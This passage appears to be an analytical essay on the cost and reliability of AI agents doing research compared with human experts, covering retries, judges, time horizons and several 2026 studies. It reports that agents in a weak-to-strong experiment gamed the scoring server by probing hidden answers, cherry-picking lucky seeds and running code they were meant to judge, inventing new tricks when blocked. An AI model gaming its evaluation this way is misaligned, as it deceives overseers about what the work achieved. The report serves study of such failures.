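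Consulting more judges may make matters worse. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote amplifies whatever verdict most judges reach, and it lowers the ceiling if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Voting lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

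Newer judges have narrowed the gap. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested one that examines candidate programs and gives verifiable feedback. On OJBench, a set of hard programming problems, a program picked at random from those written by the smaller of two Qwen models was correct 28.9% of the time. A perfect choice would have been correct 42.2% of the time with 8 candidates and 50.0% with 64. Calling the judge once per candidate beat the best published selection method in all eight settings. Calling it eight times did better, but still fell short of a perfect choice. With 64 candidates, eight calls each add up to 512 judgements per problem, which should be counted in the cost of the answer.

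Research is harder to judge than short programs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language-model judges of research agents were worse at picking the one sound run from a group than at picking it over a single flawed run. Part of the drop is expected, because a judge that picks the sound run over a flawed one 90% of the time would pick it over each of five flawed runs only 59% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. The drop was largest when the judges had to compare how the agents had worked, which meant following several long records of reasoning and tool use.

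Mistakes also do more harm when later work builds on them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of automated discovery, shows that if the verifier's error rate stays fixed, invalid results can join the accepted findings faster than new genuine ones and then influence what the system generates next. Where checking costs much more than generating, the budget for checking limits the rate of discovery. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker can test every attempt at little cost.

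### The best of many noisy scores

Open-ended problems have no pass or fail, so best-of-k keeps the attempt with the highest score. Every score contains some luck. Suppose a method answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a 400-question test, the standard deviation of its score is about 2.3 percentage points. If an agent tests 150 methods that are all this good, and their errors are unrelated, the top score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or 76%. Anthropic scored roughly 150 methods for each failure in an August 2026 study. The expected excess is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 methods, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so even a modest search produces most of the excess.

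Some of the winner's lead is real if the methods differ in quality. Let D be the standard deviation of the methods' true quality and N the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. If both are normally distributed, the real share of the lead is D²/(D² + N²) on average. For example, if D is 1 point and N is 2.3, the best-scoring of 150 methods scores about 6.5 points above the average method but is truly about 1 point better.

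An agent can gain more by spending its budget on more test questions than on more methods. Testing four times as many methods would raise the expected real gain from 1.0 to about 1.2 points. Testing the original 150 methods on four times as many questions would raise it to 1.7 points, at about the same cost if testing is the main expense. A fresh test of the winner alone won't find a better method, but it costs much less and gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, which is why METR's many reruns of each claimed speedrun improvement matter.

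An agent that sees its scores and revises its work can inflate them faster than random search would. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from that model's results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models and received the prediction error after each try. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

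*AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar gap when coding agents tried to improve other agents. Over 25 runs, the selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 points on cases held back for the final test. In nine runs, scores rose on the development cases but fell on the final test. Chance probably played a part, since the development sets had only 10 to 50 cases and the winner often led by one case or less. In 14 runs, the agents had also specialised in the kinds of task they could see.

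### Why long tasks are expensive to retry

Retries also become more expensive as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a human expert's work. The success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task t:

p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

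Here T is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

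Suppose an attempt costs A dollars for each hour the task would take a person, and the person earns W dollars an hour. Since the agent needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average, the cost ratio is

(A/W) · 2^(t/T)

The agent and the person cost the same when t = T · log₂(W/A). If an attempt costs a tenth of the human's pay, this happens at 3.3 time horizons. Halving the agent's price moves the break-even point out by only one more horizon, whereas doubling the horizon doubles it. (A long attempt may cost even more than this, because the agent rereads a growing transcript.)

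Costs rise this steeply only when the work is checked just once, at the end. Suppose an agent with a four-hour horizon attempts a 40-hour task, and each attempt costs $15 for every hour the work would take a person, plus $30 for a check. Retrying the whole task would take 1,024 attempts on average and cost about $645,000, compared with $6,000 for a person paid $150 an hour. If someone could divide the task into ten four-hour pieces and check each one before starting the next, each piece would take two attempts on average, and the total would be $1,800. Research projects often don't divide this neatly, because a wrong choice early on may pass its check and cause problems only weeks later.

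The data have never fitted a constant rate perfectly. Under Ord's model, an agent's horizon at an 80% success rate should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. After another researcher reanalysed the data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), gave up the constant rate in favour of

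p(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, the revised model is the same as the original. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task, as if an agent that got through the early part were less likely to fail later. Estimates of κ cluster around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37. The 80% horizons imply a κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which fits the revised model better than the original.

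METR's own logistic curve falls more slowly still on long tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a reason for its shape that doesn't involve accumulating mistakes: a task's length may work like an opponent's rating in chess, so that success depends on how the agent's strength compares with the task's difficulty. The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon, but a great deal beyond it. If an attempt costs a tenth of the human's pay, dividing by the success rate gives these cost ratios:

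| Task length, in time horizons | Constant failure rate | Declining rate, κ = 0.6 | Logistic curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 102 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| 20 | About 105,000 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

The break-even point rises from 3.3 horizons to 7.4 with the declining rate and to about 16 with the logistic curve. The declining-rate model predicts less success on short tasks. At a tenth of the horizon, the success rate is 84% with a κ of 0.6, compared with 93% at a constant rate. Ord adds that the horizon for 99% reliability is very uncertain, because it is 20 times shorter on the declining-rate curve than on the logistic curve, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

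However, the last two columns probably overstate how much retries help. They use the average success rate on tasks of a given length, and those tasks may differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that a logistic curve with β no greater than 1 can arise even if every task has a constant failure rate, as long as the rate differs between tasks. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.) Most successes on long tasks would then come from the easier ones, and retrying a hard one would be as unlikely to succeed as in the original model.

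Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant failure rate, two successes in two runs of a one-hour task should be as common as one success in a single run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the failure rate declined during a task, two successes on the shorter task would be rarer than one on the longer. Zhao found no clear sign of this for any model in METR's data. For the five most capable models in the first data release, two successes were more common than they would be at a constant rate, which suggests that the rate rises during the task.

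The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In the second release, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The analysis also assumes that runs of the same task are otherwise independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, but longer tasks might be harder per minute.

For a buyer, it matters more that runs of the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian, whose work Zhao cites, found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. If all tasks at the 50% horizon were equally hard, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. Zhao's formulas, with a β of 0.8, give 64% if each task has its own constant failure rate, and about 57% at the median estimate for the leading models in the second release.

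### When an expert checks every attempt

Many kinds of professional work have no automatic test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

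The researchers, who work at OpenAI, considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's cost, R the cost of review, H the cost of the human work and w the share of tasks on which experts prefer the model's version, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

If the professional instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the expected cost approaches (M + R)/w, which is the cost-of-pass with checking included. The table gives the human cost divided by the cost of each approach, so values below 1 mean using the model costs more than not using it.

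| Model | Share of tasks won | Without review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o has by far the largest saving before review but loses money once review is included. With these averages, a model has to win about 24% of the tasks to break even, since R is 24% of H. The price of the model hardly matters. GPT-5's work cost about 76 cents per task, and making it free would leave the saving at 1.18. Stronger models do better, but unless review became faster, even a model that won every time would still cost about a quarter as much as the professional.

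Some of the assumptions work against the models. Patwardhan and colleagues charge nothing for reviewing human work and assume that it is always good enough. They also count the model's version as a failure whenever experts preferred the human one, although experts most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker. The researchers point out that professionals would probably improve their instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing. Other assumptions favor the models. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and experts labeled about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic. The figures for repeated tries also depend on the model's chances of success not falling after a failure, which is unlikely if some tasks are beyond it.

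### What retries say about skill

Retrying can also make a mediocre design look like a scientific advance. *AI Agents That Matter* re-examined three elaborate agents that were among the best on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. The agents debugged their programs, reflected on their mistakes or explored alternative solutions. The paper compared them with simpler strategies. One strategy called a model again whenever its program failed the example tests, up to five times, and gradually made its output more random. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than this strategy, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

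The paper concludes that evaluations must control for cost even if nobody cares about saving money, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise accuracy. Without a simple baseline at the same cost, researchers may credit planning or reflection with a gain that came from more attempts. The paper allows that such techniques may still help on harder programming tasks, since HumanEval problems are short and their tests make retrying unusually effective.

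Retries matter to a buyer. Suppose one agent costs $1 and solves a task 10% of the time, while another costs $10 and solves it 60% of the time. With $10 to spend and a free, reliable test, a buyer could run the cheaper agent ten times and, if the attempts are independent, get a solution 65% of the time. That makes it the better purchase, but not the more skilled programmer. If its price halved, its success rate for $10 would rise to 88% with no change in the model. Without a test to identify a successful attempt, the rate would be only 10%.

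Best-of-k at equal cost therefore depends on the agent, its price and the verifier. A high result shows that the agent can find good solutions at that budget, but not that it can produce them reliably or recognise them without help. The single-attempt success rate is a better guide to reliability, and is the figure that matters when a failed attempt does damage or there is time for only one attempt.

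Comparisons with human researchers should also score both final submissions on new data. A researcher usually submits one piece of work after a day or more, while the same money may buy dozens of agent runs. Giving the agent those runs is fair, since an employer could buy them too. But if testers report the agent's highest score from the search itself, that score includes the luck of picking the best of many runs, an advantage the researcher's single submission doesn't get. Scoring on new data removes that advantage while still counting any real improvement the extra runs found.

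## A model of why agents lead at small budgets and people at large ones

Retrying doesn't help with a task that is beyond an agent. Cunningham and Shetty apply the same idea to a single open-ended problem, such as making a training program faster. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches, while the person can reach them all. With equal budgets, the robot leads at first, and the person overtakes it once the low apples run out.

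### The equation

Let λ be the share of the improvements that the agent can find, and let r_A and r_H be the rates at which the agent and the person find them per unit of spending. After a buyer has spent x_A on the agent and x_H on the person, the share still undiscovered is

λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The part before the plus sign covers improvements that both the agent and the person can find, and the rest covers those that only the person can find. The exponentials arise because each dollar spent searching uncovers a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements, so new ones become rarer as the search goes on.

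"Low" here means easy for the agent. Some low apples may be hard for people to find, so an agent with a limited reach can still improve on experts' work.

### When to stop paying for the agent

The next dollar spent on the agent finds improvements at the rate

λ · r_A · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

The next dollar spent on the person finds them at r_H times everything that remains, high or low. When the two rates are equal, the factor e^(−r_H·x_H) cancels, leaving

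λ · (r_A − r_H) · e^(−r_A·x_A) = (1 − λ) · r_H

Solving for x_A gives the agent budget at which spending should switch to the person:

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H) ]

This budget is above zero only if λ·r_A > r_H. For example, an agent that searches ten times as fast per dollar as a person is worth using first only if it can reach more than a tenth of the improvements. Otherwise it is never worth using, because people use up low and high apples in the same proportion, so the share the agent can reach never grows.

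In an invented example, λ is 0.5, spending is measured in units of $10,000, the human rate is 1, and the agent's rate is 10. The switch then comes at ln(9)/10, or 0.22 units (about $2,200). The table shows the share of all improvements found.

| Total spending | Agent alone | Person alone | Agent for $2,200, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| $2,200 | 44% | 20% | 44% |
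| $6,900 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% | 91% |

By the time of the switch, the agent has found 44% of the improvements. The person would need about $5,900 to find as many, so the agent has saved about $3,700. This is the largest possible saving, because each further dollar spent on the agent would replace less than a dollar of human work.

The curves for the agent alone and the person alone cross at about $6,900, the agent's expenditure horizon. The best point to switch from the agent to a person comes earlier, at $2,200, when the person would start to find more per additional dollar. The curves cross later because they count everything found so far, and the person has to make up the agent's early lead. Between $2,200 and $6,900, the agent would find only another 5 or 6% of the improvements, while a person who took over at $2,200 would find another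 21%. A buyer who spent up to the horizon on the agent would spend about three times the right amount.

The horizon also barely depends on the agent's price. If the price halved, doubling the agent's rate to 20, the switch would come at about $1,500 and the saving would rise to $4,900, but the horizon would stay at $6,900. Even a free agent could save only what a person would charge to find half the improvements, which is also about $6,900. Extending the agent's reach from 50% to 75% at the original price would raise the saving to $9,500 and the horizon to $13,900.

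### Second runs, earlier agents and new models

An agent that beats a person at a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily achieve twice the gain if it is run twice. METR (2026) uses the apple-picking model to explain why in its note on the expenditure horizon. In its example, the first $2,200 spent on the agent yields 44% of the improvements, and a second $2,200 yields only another 5%, because the agent has already picked most of the low apples. Spending the second $2,200 on a person instead would yield 11%.

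The agent's measured ability therefore depends on who worked on the problem before. If people have already spent $10,000, fewer apples remain, but half of them are still within the agent's reach, so its horizon is still $6,900 and its saving is still $3,700. If an identical agent has already spent $1,000, the horizon falls to about $2,900. If the earlier agent spent the full $2,200, the horizon is zero. Testers who start an agent from a published program need to know whether other agents helped to write it.

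Cunningham and Shetty's model implies that AI produces a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace. The agent does $5,900 worth of human work for $2,200, and each dollar then spent on people removes the same fraction of what remains as before. Many other economic models of automated research imply that better AI speeds up progress permanently, because it makes researchers more productive or does the work of additional researchers.

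The next jump comes when a new model can reach more of the improvements. Suppose an equally fast successor can reach 60% of the original improvements and starts where the old agent stopped. The buyer should spend about $1,300 on it, which replaces about $2,200 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that frequent releases could make a series of such jumps look like smooth progress. Progress would then be faster for as long as new models kept reaching more of the improvements, but running the same model more often would not sustain it.

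### Evidence from benchmarks and public records

METR reports that agents did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones on two older benchmarks, RE-Bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025, as the model predicts. In July 2026, METR thought this pattern still described agents well, but expected it to stop holding at some point.

Some of the apparent limit may come from agents that stop too early, because their scores flatten just as they would if the agents had nothing left to find. The blogger joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that on PaperBench, where the task is to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. On another benchmark, which allowed ten hours for training a model, several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even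 though longer runs tended to score higher.

The curves would also cross if the agent could reach every improvement but tended to get stuck during a run. In that case, a fresh run would find new improvements, whereas under the apple-picking model it would find few. The split-budget tests by McFadyen and colleagues give mixed evidence, since fresh runs helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam than on FrontierMath.

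Another possible test is whether agents' ideas are shallower than people's. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by then in the NanoGPT speedrun by how obvious each idea was. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and all four ideas were rated shallow or moderate. But they looked much like recent human records chosen at random, so these four cases can't show whether agents' ideas are shallower. One of the agents also found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

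Shallow ideas can still be valuable. METR attributes about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold in total, to the shallow and moderate records, and people contributed nearly all of those records. In another example, from Cunningham and Shetty, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, together cutting training time by about 11%, and Karpathy hadn't found them by hand. Cunningham and Shetty estimate only loosely how much human work agents could replace on such problems in March 2026, giving about a week in one place and around a month in another.

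The model can also help interpret the public record. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared trends in three fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The widely used program cURL, for example, had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematical results had probably accelerated, but seven series on optimisation, including the speedrun, showed no clear change.

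METR found the optimisation result puzzling, because another group had reported improving on the best known solutions to all five problems it tried. Small one-time gains could explain both findings, since a single jump of a few percent is hard to see in a long series. However, METR also suggests that AI laboratories may be keeping some discoveries secret and that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. If the agents' limited reach is the better explanation, agents of one generation should find fewer and fewer vulnerabilities in software they have already searched.

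### What the model leaves out

The equation assumes that people and agents search without helping each other. In practice, a researcher can suggest a direction, let an agent test it and then interpret the results. METR expects such a team to do better than either alone if people choose well when to use the agent, but it also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it. If teams do better, comparing separate curves underestimates the value of agents.

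The model's stock of improvements is also fixed from the start. In real research, one discovery often makes others possible, and a new idea from a person may give agents many small variations to try. Cunningham and Shetty mention this but leave it out to keep the model simple. They also leave out the scarce computing power that experiments require, and researchers' ability to direct their search towards promising areas.

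λ also varies within a field. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to reach a smaller share of improvements in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, because testing whether a change works at scale costs a lot. They expect agents to reach a larger share in prompts and harnesses, where an agent can try many variations cheaply.

They do allow λ to grow in a second version of the model, designed for AI research that improves the agents themselves. Each generation of agents finds everything within its reach, and people find some of the rest. The next generation's reach is

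λ_next = β · max(0, a − ā)

Here a is the share of improvements found so far, ā is the minimum needed to build a useful agent, and β is how much reach each further discovery adds. Without human help, progress sustains itself only if β · f(λ) > 1, where f(λ) is the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach. If β is 1.5 and f is 1, extending the reach by 2 percentage points extends the next generation's reach by 3. If f falls to 0.5, the next extension is only 1.5 points, and progress slows. The outcome depends on whether many improvements lie just out of reach, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty describe the second version as only a proof of concept.

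### Long-open problems in mathematics

Agents' reach can grow quickly, as recent results in mathematics show. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model had found new solutions to four of about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353. That month, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

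In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that by September an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis.

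A λ that rises with each model can describe that year, but a fixed λ cannot. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who had predicted that each big advance in the models would bring a few more problems within reach. Controlled tests show the same pattern. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a problem of average difficulty was 63 percentage points more likely to be within the newest model's reach than the oldest's. The gains were mostly on the harder problems, although the test had only 12 of these.

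Even so, a single model at a given time may be able to solve only a few hard problems, however large the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom, who runs the main online list of these problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. AI systems had been working through the list for months by then, so they had probably already solved many of the easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see how the number of solutions grows with larger budgets and more attempts. If each model can solve only a fixed set of problems, that number should soon level off.

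OpenAI's ten results look much cheaper. The tokens for all ten solutions would cost around $2,000, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. But OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. OpenAI did not disclose how many it failed to solve or what those attempts cost, so we know that Astra could solve some famous problems but not what share.

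Some commentators thought AI's successes in mathematics suggested a limit. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described them as mostly counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. The Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that AI solves only problems that turn out to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had said in advance that solving this problem would be a warning sign of very advanced AI. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still forecast a proof around 2035.

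The proof also involved both kinds of help that the equation leaves out. Alpöge had identified a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the hypothesis. Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on October 6 to the proof on November 16. People have also built on AI discoveries. After the unit distance result, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

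The assumption about people fits mathematics even less well. In the equation, a person can find every improvement, and finds the high ones as quickly as the low ones. A problem that has been open since 1859 is clearly much harder for people than most, yet this one came within reach of an agent with a mathematician's guidance. It may be more realistic to assume that people and agents can each solve some problems that the other can't solve at any practical cost. On problems that only agents can solve, a larger budget for both sides would not put people ahead.

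## Experiments that set agents against researchers

The apple-picking model predicts that agents will do better than people when both sides spend little, and worse when both spend a lot. In four studies from 2026, agents worked on AI research problems that people had also worked on. The agents did better than the people in two studies and much worse in the other two. None of the studies gave both sides the same budget, and each published only part of the costs.

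### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. AI safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and its result was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

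PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the student was right 64.6% of the time.

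Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The team then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store of code and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. The agents came up with methods, trained models and built on one another's results. After five days and a combined 800 hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a cost of about $18,000 for tokens and model training.

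### The weak-to-strong result in different units

The published accounts don't include the two researchers' hours or pay. If both worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour.

| Unit | Agents | Researchers | Agents' amount divided by researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on the calendar | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Hours of work | 800 | 112 | 7.1 |
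| Dollars, at $150 an hour | $18,000 | $16,800 | 1.07 |
| Dollars, at $640 an hour | $18,000 | $71,700 | 0.25 |
| Processor hours | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

An hour of an agent's work cost about $22.50, less than a sixth of the researchers' assumed hourly wage, but the agents worked seven times as many hours. The total costs were therefore nearly equal, and the agents won by a wide margin. The costs would be equal at a wage of about $161 an hour.

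An equal-hours comparison would have required stopping the agents after 112 hours, when they had spent about $2,500, or giving each researcher another 344 hours. The extra time would have brought each researcher's total to ten working weeks and their combined cost to $120,000. Nobody knows how far the researchers would have got in that time, so someone who thinks hours are the fair unit can accept every published number and still consider the contest undecided.

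The dollar comparison depends on how many hours the researchers worked in the "seven days". If they took a weekend off, they worked 80 hours for $12,000, and the agents cost 1.5 times as much. If they worked twelve-hour days, they cost $25,200, and the agents cost 0.7 times as much. The $16,800 also excludes the researchers' own training runs, whereas the agents' bill includes theirs. If the researchers' runs cost $2,000, the ratio of agent cost to researcher cost would fall from 1.07 to 0.96. None of these corrections is large enough to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

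### What the agents started with

A more serious problem is that the two sides had different jobs. The researchers were tuning known methods to provide a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two researchers who had spent the week trying to beat the baseline might have scored well above 0.23. The result is good evidence that $18,000 of agent work can greatly improve on a week of tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats $17,000 of original research.

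The agents also received the code for the baseline methods, so some of the researchers' week of work contributed to the agents' result. Getting from nothing to 0.97 this way cost about $35,000, nearly half of it for people's work. Having the code may have made little difference, since the methods were already public and a capable agent could probably have programmed them itself, but the team didn't run agents without the code.

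People also helped, at almost no cost, by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. In a second trial, nine agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. This was still well above the researchers' score, but the few lines of human advice added roughly another 0.3.

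The $18,000 excludes the labour of building the test environment, the many development runs before the main experiment, and the time people spent looking for cheating. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a coding test, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

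The 0.97 probably includes some luck because scoring was unlimited, so results on new problems are a better guide. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, and a single trial can't settle the matter. The equal-cost calculation counts a PGR of 0.97 as what the money bought, but a laboratory wants a better way to train its next model, so the money was well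 spent only if some of the methods work outside two small Qwen models.

### Proposals against a search

Anthropic's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the result to choose its next method. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

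On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another would score 48%. A method that failed to improve results on one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the rest. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

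The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours per idea to write a detailed proposal for a training method, which the study team then implemented and scored. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They never saw their scores and could not revise their proposals.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals by six researchers. Those figures compare the best method from each run with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both used the same central idea of training the model to answer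 under pressure as it does without pressure.

Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison because the researchers could not iterate. This restriction matters more under a geometric mean, since a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero. An agent whose method left one benchmark unchanged saw the zero and could fix the method with another half hour of training, while a researcher whose otherwise good proposal had the same flaw was left with a zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents could win with their first method that did both.

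The team also cautions that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. The team sees the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

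### What $4 an hour leaves out

The study estimates that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents worked 32 hours and used $128 of inference before they passed the best human idea. The 30 human proposals cost up to $1,200 each, or $36,000 in total. That is up to about $5,100 per problem, roughly 40 times the $128 spent on the agents.

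But the $4 covers only inference, not the processors that trained and scored every method. A search of 150 methods needs about 75 processor hours for training alone. The weak-to-strong study's figure of $22.50 an hour includes model training, so it gives a rough idea of the difference, although the agents and experiments were not the same. At that rate, passing the best human idea would cost $720, about a seventh of the cost of the proposals, and a full 48-hour search would cost about $5,400, slightly more than the proposals.

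Experiments on larger models raise the true cost much further above $4 an hour per agent. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of twelve agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and gave each agent eight H100 processors. Each run used about 16,000 processor hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 an hour. That is four times the roughly $8,000 that inference for twelve agents would cost at $4 an hour each.

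The $4 also excludes human labor. The team inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark before accepting it, and built the harness that kept the agents from seeing the test data. A second model read the code of every proposed method to look for forbidden shortcuts, and the $4 may not include the cost of its tokens either. The human figure of $150 an hour doesn't cover implementing the proposals, training each one three times or having another expert review it.

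The searches had diminishing returns. Across the ten problems, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. At $2 per processor hour, those last 80 hours cost about $15,000, which was about half the cost of the run.

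Some of the later gains may not have been worth much. The team tested four methods for each of two problems with Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.4, where lower is safer. The top method lowered it to 5.7, which is no better given the margin of error. Four methods per problem are too few to show that the second half of the improvement was useless, and the team presents this as an open question.

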